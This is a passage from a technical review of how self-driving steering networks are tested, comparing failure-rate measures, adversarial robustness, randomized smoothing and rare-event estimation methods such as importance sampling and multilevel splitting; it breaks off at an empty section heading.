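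The missing denominator also affects the comparison between snow and rain. The paper lists two Udacity recordings, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames, but doesn't specify which frames each count covers. Autumn had about twice as many failures in snow as in rain. If the snow test used the longer recording and the rain test the shorter one, the failure rates at 10 degrees would be 76% for snow and 94% for rain, so rain would have the higher rate. If both tests used all the frames, the rates would be 56% for snow and 25% for rain.

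### What each way of counting measures

Suppose a tester applies m strengths of a transformation to each of n seeds, and let eᵢₖ be the steering error on seed i at strength k. With the whole grid, the tester can calculate two quite different percentages:

share of all images that fail = (number of pairs i, k with eᵢₖ > τ) / (n · m)

share of seeds that fail at least once = (number of seeds i with maxₖ eᵢₖ > τ) / n

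The first is an average-case measure. It is a true failure rate when every seed and every strength is equally likely. But the tester chooses that distribution, and it does not reflect how often a car meets each condition. DeepTest's grid gives rotations of 3 and 30 degrees the same weight, although cameras on cars seldom tilt by 30 degrees. Adding ten very mild strengths to the list would lower the percentage even if the network stayed the same.

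The second is a worst case restricted to the strengths on the list. It measures whether the network fails near a given seed at any of those strengths. Adding mild strengths cannot lower it. The two measures can differ widely, as they did for Engstrom and colleagues' rotated and shifted photographs.

DeepTest's published counts are not enough to calculate the second measure, the share of seeds that failed at least once, because they don't show which seed each failure came from. Chauffeur had 152 simple failures, 97 of them from brightness changes, and a seed can fail at most ten times from brightness. If the test used 1,000 seeds, between 10 and 152 of them failed at least once, or 1% to 15.2%.

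Rambo's 77% is neither a failure rate nor a worst case, because it comes from a guided search. The program keeps images that activate new neurons and builds the next ones from them, so its images are not a random sample from any stated distribution. It also doesn't select for large steering errors. It may keep an image on which the network steers perfectly and discard one that would have sent the car off the road, if only the first activates new neurons.

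### Searching for the largest violation

A metamorphic relation becomes a worst-case test when a search algorithm varies the strength to try to maximise the violation. Yousefizadeh and colleagues' method, CoCoMEGA, does this for complete drives by InterFuser in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser is a driving system that combines several cameras with lidar, which measures distances with a laser. It was among the best systems on CARLA's public leaderboard when they ran the tests.

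They took 13 relations from earlier papers and sorted them into three groups:

- Five relations require the car to slow down by at least 20%, for instance when a pedestrian appears at the roadside, night falls or rain begins.
- Two require the steering to stay within one degree when the fog or weather changes. One of these is the relation from DeepRoad.
- Six require the steering to stay within one degree when the car avoids an obstacle and something else changes, such as the obstacle's speed.

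CoCoMEGA evolves one population of driving scenarios and another of sets of changes, such as "add a pedestrian here and make it rain". It pairs members of the two populations, simulates each scenario with and without the changes, and measures how far the outcome falls short of the relation. For example, if a car drives at 10 metres per second in the original scenario and the relation requires 8 or less after the change, a speed of 9.2 is a violation of 1.2. The program averages the violation over the part of the drive where the relation should apply, such as while the pedestrian is close.

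The score of a scenario or a set of changes is its largest violation with any partner. The program breeds the next generation from high scorers. It also removes candidates that closely resemble a better one, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same failure.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared CoCoMEGA with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenarios and changes together in one population. Each method had ten runs of 200 simulations. On the slowing-down relations, when violations had to measure at least 1.0 and differ moderately from one another, CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 distinct violations per run, compared with 2.1 for random search and 1.8 for the genetic algorithm. Across all the thresholds they tried, CoCoMEGA found 87% more than random search and 83% more than the genetic algorithm.

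CoCoMEGA's advantage is clearest for severe violations. With a minimum severity of 0.3, random search found violations of an average of 92% of the five slowing-down relations, and CoCoMEGA found violations of all five. With a minimum of 1.5, the figures were 22% for random search and 56% for CoCoMEGA. When the minimum severity was low and the failures had to be very different from one another, the two simpler methods found more failures. A tester who wants a broad collection of minor failures may therefore not need CoCoMEGA.

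None of these numbers is a failure rate, because CoCoMEGA chooses its own scenarios and the count leaves out violations that resemble each other. Yousefizadeh and colleagues say that measuring a failure rate is a different objective. Of the three methods, only random search could estimate one. The estimate would have to use its full results, before similar violations are removed, and would apply only to the distribution from which it draws scenarios.

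A violation is also not necessarily dangerous. A car travelling at only 3 metres per second breaks the first group's requirement if it doesn't slow to 2.4 when a pedestrian appears. To assess the danger, Yousefizadeh and colleagues showed three safety engineers the 50 most severe cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, the engineers' average agreement that the cases involved a safety risk was 4.52, 4.12 and 4.46. This supports using the relations to find serious problems, but the engineers did not rate milder cases, which are more likely to be harmless.

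Their review of related work includes other uses of metamorphic relations. One group uses them inside a simulator to separate true failures from false alarms. Another uses a tool called Decictor to change the surroundings without affecting the best path, then checks whether the driving system still chooses that path. Among more recent work, Ghalan and colleagues' 2026 calculation comes closest to completing DeepTest's programme for fog, because it doesn't depend on a list of fog strengths.

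No method broke either of the weather relations for steering, in contrast to the results of DeepTest and DeepRoad. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser handles changes of weather well. Its lidar may help, since the older networks used only a camera. But their scoring also makes such failures hard to detect. The program first aligns the two drives in time to match as closely as possible, then averages the difference in steering and subtracts the permitted difference. If the average covers the whole drive, as it does for their relation about slowing down in bad weather, a swerve of 10 degrees that lasts for 5% of the drive adds only 0.5 degrees, so the drive passes even if the car left its lane. A search for the worst steering error would have to score each drive by its largest deviation.

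## How a failure rate relates to adversarial robustness

Metamorphic tests mostly count failures under changes such as brighter light, fog or rain. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst possible small change to the pixels. A steering network can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other, and a linear model is enough to show why.

### Three changes of the same size

Suppose a grey image has 10,000 pixels. The steering model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

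f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ

Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. There are 5,050 positive weights and 4,950 negative ones, so they sum to 0.1. Now change every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale, in three different ways:

- **Worst change.** Raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the rest. All 10,000 contributions push the same way, so the output moves by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. That is 2.5 degrees on Tian and colleagues' scale, where 1 means 25 degrees.
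- **Random noise.** Toss a coin for each pixel to decide whether to raise or lower it. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.025 degrees.
- **Brightness.** Raise every pixel. The output moves by 0.01 times the sum of the weights, which is also 0.001.

All three changes have an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 1, yet the worst one moves the steering 100 times as far as the others.

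For random noise, the factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels, because with d pixels the worst shift grows in proportion to d and the random shift in proportion to √d. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which has three values per pixel, the factor is about 222. The factor for brightness instead depends on how nearly the positive and negative weights balance. If all the weights were positive, brightening the image would be the worst change.

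With a tolerance of 0.10, random noise of this size would have to produce a shift of 100 standard deviations to cause a failure. The failure rate is therefore effectively zero, and no feasible number of random tests would find a failure. But the worst change of the same size produces a shift of 0.10, which is right at the tolerance.

### The square root of the dimension in real networks

Neural networks aren't linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a similar result for many nonlinear classifiers. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier puts in a different class. In a random direction, the distance to a different class is about r√d. If the boundary between the classes is nearly flat, only about 1/√d of a step in a random direction is towards it. For a steering network, the corresponding boundary is the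 surface on which the error reaches the tolerance τ.

An attacker who can freely combine m random directions needs a change of about √(d/m) · r, where d is the number of dimensions and r is the size of the change an unrestricted attacker needs. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large as r.

The proof requires a smooth boundary with little curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, and the maximum curvature the proof allows is proportional to m/d. In tests on four image classifiers, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, for m down to 1% of d. They could check the curvature only on two-dimensional slices, where their estimate met the condition for m at about a thousandth of d. The proof requires a much flatter boundary for a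 single random direction, so there is weaker evidence that the theorem applies to plain random noise.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguishes robustness to adversarial perturbations from robustness to random noise for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise correlated between pixels.

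### From a failure rate to the nearest failure

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a measured failure rate under noise to predict how close the nearest failure is. The prediction assumes that the failures fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance r from the seed, and that the noise added to each pixel value is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

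1. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, because movement parallel to it brings the image no closer.
2. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are.
3. The image fails if this number exceeds r, which has probability μ = Φ(−r/σ). As before, Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve.
4. Solving for r gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

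If 1% of the noisy images fail, the nearest failure is 2.33σ from the seed. With 10,000 pixels, the noise typically has length 100σ, so the nearest failure is about 43 times closer to the seed than most noisy images are.

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| One in a million | 4.75σ |

Reducing the failure rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only about doubles the distance to the nearest failure. A steering network can be wrong on either side of the reference angle. If the seed lies midway between two flat boundaries and each side contributes half of the 1%, the nearest failure is 2.58σ away.

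Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet). For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies failed, then searched for the nearest failure with projected gradient descent. Most results were close to the prediction. The largest departures came from a network whose training data included attacks on it (adversarial training), and its nearest known failures were further away than predicted. Since a gradient attack can miss closer failures, all the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

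The prediction can be much further off for individual images. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, an attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle rate.

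### When the boundary curves

Without the half-space assumption, a 1% failure rate hardly constrains the distance from the seed to the nearest failure. The failures might include a tiny pocket right beside the seed, too small for random noise to hit. Or they might all lie outside a ball centred on the seed. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every noisy copy is close to 100σ from the seed, and 1% of copies are more than about 101.6σ away. If the failures are exactly the points beyond that distance, the rate is still 1%, but the nearest failure is more than 40 times as far away as the formula predicts.

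For failures of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. In the example with the ball, most noisy images are about 100σ from the seed and the failures begin at 101.6σ, so half of the noisy images are within about 1.6σ of a failure, which is less than the guaranteed 2.33σ. The guarantee applies only to the noisy images, though, and a driver's camera normally produces images closer to the clean seed.

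Ford and colleagues also found an exception to the half-space picture, an adversarially trained network that classifies handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had observed that it resists small changes by turning each pixel fully black or white. The training made the network more robust to small attacks but increased its failure rate under noise. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network.

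### Turning a noise failure rate into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of curved boundaries by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and return the most common class. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the majority vote is correct on every image within an L2 distance of

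R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This is the same expression as in the half-space calculation, but here it guarantees that no attack shorter than R can make the majority vote fail, whatever shape the failures form. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and more of them may fail. Cohen and colleagues show that the failure rate rises most when the failures fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The rate then becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half when the length of δ reaches R.

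The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original network could misclassify the seed itself and still classify nearly all the noisy copies correctly. A developer who certifies the smoothed model but installs the original in a car therefore has no guarantee for the installed network.

Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet images against any change with an L2 size below 0.5. Such a change could move a thousand pixel values by four steps each on the 0-to-255 scale. The guaranteed share fell to 12% for changes of size below 3.0, where the model needed so much noise that it classified only 44% of unmodified images correctly. Each guarantee took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and it holds with 99.9% confidence because the program can only estimate μ from samples.

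A steering network outputs a number, so there is no majority to count. Averaging the outputs over the noisy copies gives a weak guarantee. Suppose the outputs can range from −1 to 1 and their average is 0. Without more information about them, a change of L2 size σ might move the average to 0.68, because the limit has to allow for rare outputs at the ends of the range.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. They prove that under any change smaller than ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the outputs for the unmodified image:

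lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

For ε = σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 16% of the noisy copies steer further left than −0.03 and 16% steer further right than 0.05, no change smaller than σ can push the median outside the range from −0.03 to 0.05. In terms of failure rates, if at most 1% of the noisy copies steer too far left and at most 1% too far right, the median stays within the tolerance for every change smaller than 2.33σ.

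Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on object detectors, not steering networks. Smoothing lowered the detection score of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, from 48.66% to about 32%, and the score they could guarantee against changes up to 0.36 was about 4%. Part of the difficulty was matching up lists of boxes that differ from one noisy copy to the next, a problem that doesn't arise when the output is a single steering angle. The guarantee was probably also loose, since an actual attack lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1%. Each image needed 2,000 runs of the detector, too many for a driving system that has 33 milliseconds per image.

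### Guarantees over brightness and fog

The noise can also be added to the brightness of the whole image instead of to individual pixels. The proofs hold for any function, including f(x₀ + b · 1), the steering angle as a function of the brightness shift b. Suppose the model adds a random brightness shift with a standard deviation of 0.1 to many copies of an image and returns the median angle. If at most 1% of the copies fail on each side, the median stays within the tolerance for any brightness shift up to 0.233, ignoring pixels that reach full black or white. On a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, such a shift has an L2 size of about 52, which is much larger than the pixel guarantees but covers only one direction.

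Smoothing over brightness works because the car can brighten or darken any image it receives, and two brightness shifts have the same effect as one shift by their sum. Other changes are harder to smooth over. Rotating a digital image twice differs slightly from rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. A developer can vary fog freely in a simulator, but on the road the model has only the camera image, so the car would need to add and remove realistic fog without knowing how dense the existing fog is. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites two earlier papers on smoothing guarantees for image transformations.

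The 2026 calculation by Ghalan and colleagues needs no smoothing, so its guarantee applies to the steering network that would go into the car. But it covers only blends of two rendered pictures. A guarantee over all the scenes of the seven-line Scenic program would be much harder to obtain, because the sun, the fog and the positions of both cars would have to vary together.

### Fog covers a thin surface

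A low failure rate under Gaussian noise at least comes from a test that can move an image in any direction in image space, whereas fog and brightness changes can move it in very few. Changing the brightness of a seed image moves it along a single line through a space of 49,152 dimensions. Varying six scene parameters produces a surface with at most six dimensions, and tests on that surface do not show how the network responds in any other direction.

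Three linear models, each taking 10,000 pixels as input, show how little a brightness test can reveal. The weights in each model sum to 0.1, and each pixel again changes by 0.01.

| Weights | Shift from brightness | Typical shift from random noise | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 5,050 at 0.001 and 4,950 at −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 5,005 at 0.01 and 4,995 at −0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

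The worst shifts of the three differ by a factor of 1,000. Random noise distinguishes them, but a brightness test gives exactly the same result for all three.

The result of Fawzi and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the gap for a real network. If six scene parameters acted like six random directions, the nearest failure among their images would be √(49,152/6), or about 90, times as far away as the nearest failure a pixel attack could reach. But fog is not a random direction. A network may have learned to respond strongly to the contrast that fog removes, which would make the gap smaller. Fawzi and colleagues also tried structured changes, adding faint copies of words such as "SPAIN" to a photograph in different positions and sizes. Using one such direction for every 228 dimensions, they fooled a classifier with a change too faint to see. Their attack combined hundreds of patterns, many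 more than the number of scene parameters in a typical driving test.

A guarantee against pixel attacks likewise doesn't show how a model will handle changes in weather. An L2 radius of 0.5 around a 128-by-128 colour image allows a uniform brightness shift of only 0.0023, or about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. DeepTest's smallest brightness change was 10 steps. The DeepTest failure counts therefore don't measure adversarial robustness, and no realistic pixel guarantee would have ruled out those failures.

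### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

Geometry alone doesn't determine whether networks that resist attacks also tend to cope with bad weather. Ford and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions at five strengths. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over all strengths.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) |
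|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The two kinds of robustness tended to improve together on average, but not in every condition. Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise and blur, but in fog it nearly tripled the error rate, from 9.6% to 27.3%. In the densest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. This may be because fog makes the useful differences between pixels fainter, and a network trained to ignore small differences stops detecting them sooner.

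For driving, the fog row matters more than the average. A developer who made a steering network harder to attack in this way might make it worse at steering in fog. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from image classifiers built in early 2019 or before and includes only one adversarially trained network tested on these corruptions. Even among scene parameters, robustness to one doesn't reliably carry over to another, as Bulat and colleagues' tests of driving agents showed.

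Small details of the test can also outweigh the effect of training. An ImageNet network trained with noise was 57% accurate on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the images as compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues point out that a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Noise tests can help expose defences that only appear to resist adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had stopped gradient attacks by making the gradients useless, without moving the failures further from the original inputs. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised suspicion from the start.

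### Between the average and the worst case

Several measures fall between a failure rate and a worst-case error. The simplest is the worst of k random draws, which Engstrom and colleagues used with k = 10 for rotations and shifts. If each draw fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, the probability of at least one failure is 63%, and with k = 1,000 it is above 99.99%. The same network can therefore have a failure rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether the tester counts single images that fail or sets of a hundred with at least one failure. Any comparison between two networks has to use the same k.

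The formula assumes that every seed has the same p. If instead 1% of the seeds always fail and the rest never do, the failure rate is still 1%, but the worst-of-100 figure is also 1%. Engstrom and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 lie between these extremes. One random rotation and shift produced an error on 39.1% of images. If all images had been equally vulnerable, the worst of ten draws would have produced an error on 99.3% of them. The actual figure was 79.9%, so some images must be much harder to misclassify than others.

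Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a continuous scale instead. For an error e under a stated distribution of changes, they compute

(average of eᵠ)^(1/q)

where the exponent is q in both places. At q = 1, this is the ordinary average. Larger values of q give more weight to large errors, and as q goes to infinity the result approaches the worst case. For the earlier example of a network with an error of 0.45 at one rare fog level, the scale looks like this:

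| q | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.43 |
| Infinity (worst case) | 0.45 |

Random sampling estimates these values badly when q is large, because they depend almost entirely on rare errors. A hundred random drives would miss the bad fog level 61% of the time, and the estimate for q = 10 would then be at most 0.05 instead of 0.26. Rice and colleagues therefore start with random changes and gradually shift the sampling towards changes that cause large errors. Their method can use gradients but doesn't need them, so in principle it suits both pixels and scene parameters. On image classifiers, they found a clear trade-off, as different training methods did best at different values of q.

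Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no obvious meaning. A developer can't easily explain why q = 10 is safe enough and q = 5 is not. They propose choosing a share of changes that the network may get wrong, here called a. A seed counts as a failure only if

Pr( the network is wrong on the changed image ) > a

For a numerical error, the corresponding measure is the smallest value that the error exceeds with probability at most a. When a = 0, this is effectively the worst case. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training lowers accuracy to protect against a few very rare changes. They prove that in certain high-dimensional problems, a classifier that only has to resist most changes can keep the best possible accuracy on unmodified data. When they counted a CIFAR-10 image as correct only if the network classified it correctly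 under 99% of the changes in a small L∞ ball, their training method scored six percentage points higher than the alternatives.

In high dimensions, resisting 99% of the changes in a pixel ball is much closer to resisting the average change than to resisting all of them. A network can therefore pass the 99% test and have almost no protection against an attacker. In the linear model at the start of this section, if each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01, the steering moves by less than 0.0015 in 99% of cases. The worst change in the same ball moves it by 0.1.

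Both approaches require the tester to supply a distribution of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) cite both papers, and the second 2025 work deals with risk estimates when that distribution is unknown.

With only a few scene parameters, the allowed share a is easier to interpret, and choosing it becomes a decision about safety. In the fog example, a = 0 gives an error of 0.45. Raising a to 0.5% lowers the result to 0.05, within the tolerance of 0.10, so the network passes. It still makes large steering errors for 0.5% of its driving time, or 18 seconds in every hour.

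## Estimating how likely a found failure is

Gradient attacks and scene searches find failures but don't estimate how likely they are. Random sampling can estimate this, but it can miss rare failures. Some methods combine the two by searching for failures deliberately and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

### What a clean record proves

If a network's failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

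p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A network that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.1%. With a higher rate, the chance of such a clean record would be below 5%.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. At ten seconds per simulated drive, that is 347 days on one simulator or 22 days on sixteen. The network also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. Even if its true failure rate were one in ten million, it would fail at least once in 26% of such sets of three million tests.

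The tests must be independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. At 20 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover only two and a half minutes of one road.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs needed to measure a rate p as roughly 1/(pε²), where ε is the relative error the tester will accept. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% would take 100 million runs, or 32 years on one simulator.

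### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenes from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. It then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change. If D(θ) is the probability of scene θ in ordinary driving and Q(θ) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from N drives is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ D(θᵢ)/Q(θᵢ), summed over the drives that fail.

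Suppose dense fog covers 0.1% of driving, and a network fails on 10% of foggy drives but never in clear weather. Its failure rate is 0.01%, and 1,000 ordinary drives would miss the problem 90% of the time. The tester instead runs half the drives in fog:

| | Clear | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary driving | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure | 1.998 | 0.002 |
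| Drives | 500 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 0 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 14% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 526,000 drives for the same accuracy.

The method is much less reliable when the proposal does not account for a kind of failure. Suppose the network also fails on one clear drive in 10,000, so that its true failure rate is about 0.02%. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 clear drives fails, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one does fail, it adds 0.2 percentage points and makes the estimate about ten times too high.

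The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities, but building it requires already knowing the failure rate. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated this proposal with the cross-entropy method. They simulated a motorway with five other cars and tested a network based on DAVE-2 that also received lidar readings. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they carried on as they were.

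The learned proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but its estimates of the event rate were lower at all four thresholds compared. With a threshold of 0.24 seconds and 50,000 drives per method, importance sampling with the learned proposal gave an estimate of 19.0 events per 100,000 drives (standard error 3.1), and plain sampling gave 43.2 (standard error 9.0). This pattern would appear if the proposal rarely sampled some kinds of failure, but it could also be due to chance.

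The weights also become unstable as parameters are added. If the proposal doubles the probability of each of 20 independent parameter values, the scene's weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and a few scenes with much larger weights can dominate the estimate. Long drives cause the same problem because each time step adds more random quantities. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore lets the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation.

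### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For a steering error e(θ) with tolerance τ, their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 scenes from D and measure the steering error on each.
2. Set a level that the worst 10% of the scenes reach.
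3. Discard the other scenes and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the error below the level, and accept the others at rates that keep the scenes distributed as in D.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches τ.
6. Multiply the shares of scenes that reached each level.

If five levels each keep 10% of the scenes and 30% of the final set fail, the failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

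Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 requirements for the network, and formal verification showed that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

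Those three seconds still involve many runs of a very small network. With 1,000 random steps per copy, splitting takes about 50 million evaluations to estimate a rate of three in a million. Plain sampling with the same number would find about 150 failures and estimate the rate to within about 8%. Splitting has a clear advantage for much rarer failures. At a rate of one in a billion, it needs roughly 90 million evaluations, and plain sampling with that many would probably find no failures.

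A driving simulator allows far fewer runs. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in CARLA, starting with only 450 scenes. They varied the weather and the behaviour of five other cars, and counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure. About one ten-second drive in 10,000 failed, which they convert to one failure in 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000.

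The failures divided into four groups, according to whether there was rain or direct sunlight and whether the cars' speeds differed a little or a lot. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera. The perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner did not allow enough for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. The mileage figure doesn't transfer directly to real cars because most of them also had radar, which the simulator lacked.

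Splitting can miss failures too. If all the surviving scenes are close to one kind of failure, small random steps may never reach another. Webb and colleagues also stop and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which does not prove safety. They note that the method may be unsuitable against an attacker, who needs only one failure, however improbable.

### Neural bridge sampling

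Splitting moves scenes at random and doesn't use the direction in which the error rises. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, add gradients. Simply following a gradient towards failure would bring many scenes together in the same places, and their numbers would no longer reflect their probabilities. Neural bridge sampling instead changes the distribution gradually:

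D(θ) · exp(−β · m(θ)), with m(θ) = max(0, τ − e(θ))

Here m is the margin by which a scene avoids failure. A failing scene has m = 0 and keeps its full weight. A scene with a margin of 0.1 keeps 37% of its weight at β = 10 and 0.7% at β = 50. The logarithm of this expression has the gradient

∇log D(θ) − β · ∇m(θ)

The first term pulls scenes towards common conditions, and the second pushes them towards failure. The method works as follows:

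1. Draw scenes from D, where β is zero.
2. Raise β and copy the scenes in proportion to the weight they keep.
3. Move the copies with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to propose moves and follows rules that preserve the new distribution.
4. Compare the scenes from before and after the change to estimate the factor by which the total weight has shrunk.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a chosen share of the scenes fail.
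6. Multiply all the shrinkage factors by the share that fails.

If the weight shrinks to a tenth of its previous value four times and half of the final scenes fail, the failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or 0.005%. Step 4 is accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap, so a neural network warps each one towards a standard bell curve, which gives the method its name.

Sinha and colleagues compared two agents that drive a simulated racing car from images, using tracks whose shape was set by 24 parameters that they varied. The agents averaged almost identical scores, 903 and 899, but they scored 150 or less at estimated rates of about 25 and 9.5 per million.

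The simulator's renderer did not supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores and used its gradients. Neural bridge sampling had typical errors of 48% and 35% on the two rates, compared with about 100% for plain sampling with the same number of simulations. Splitting did little better than plain sampling, with errors of 101% and 90%. The approximate gradients therefore helped, but a tester would still need several runs to tell two similar agents apart.

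### The most likely failure

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each moment of a drive, the program chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movement. Its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the drive ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

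Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied this to lidar perception in simulated rain. They tested a system that tracks other vehicles and predicts their paths, so the results apply only indirectly to steering networks. A physics-based rain model removed or moved lidar points in 123 recordings made in clear weather, and the search could choose among three rain rates at each step. The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than two metres, or predicted a path that ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position.

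| Test | Recordings with a failure: stress testing | Recordings with a failure: random search |
|---|---|---|
| Rain of 20–40 mm per hour, all failures | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Rain of 5–15 mm per hour, all failures | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Rain of 5–15 mm per hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

These percentages, which Delecki and colleagues call failure rates, are the share of recordings on which a search found at least one failure in up to 2,000 attempts. Like DeepXplore's counts, they measure the search's success. Stress testing took 90 minutes per recording, compared with 60 for random search, so part of its lead may come from the extra time.

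Even when a search correctly finds the most likely failure, that failure's probability can be much lower than the overall probability of failure. Suppose one failing sequence has a probability of one in 10,000, and a million others each have a probability of one in 100 million. The first is the most likely single failure, but the others together occur in 1% of drives, a hundred times as often. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to return failures that no driver could avoid and to repeat the same types. They changed the reward to counter both tendencies.

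### Where the distribution comes from

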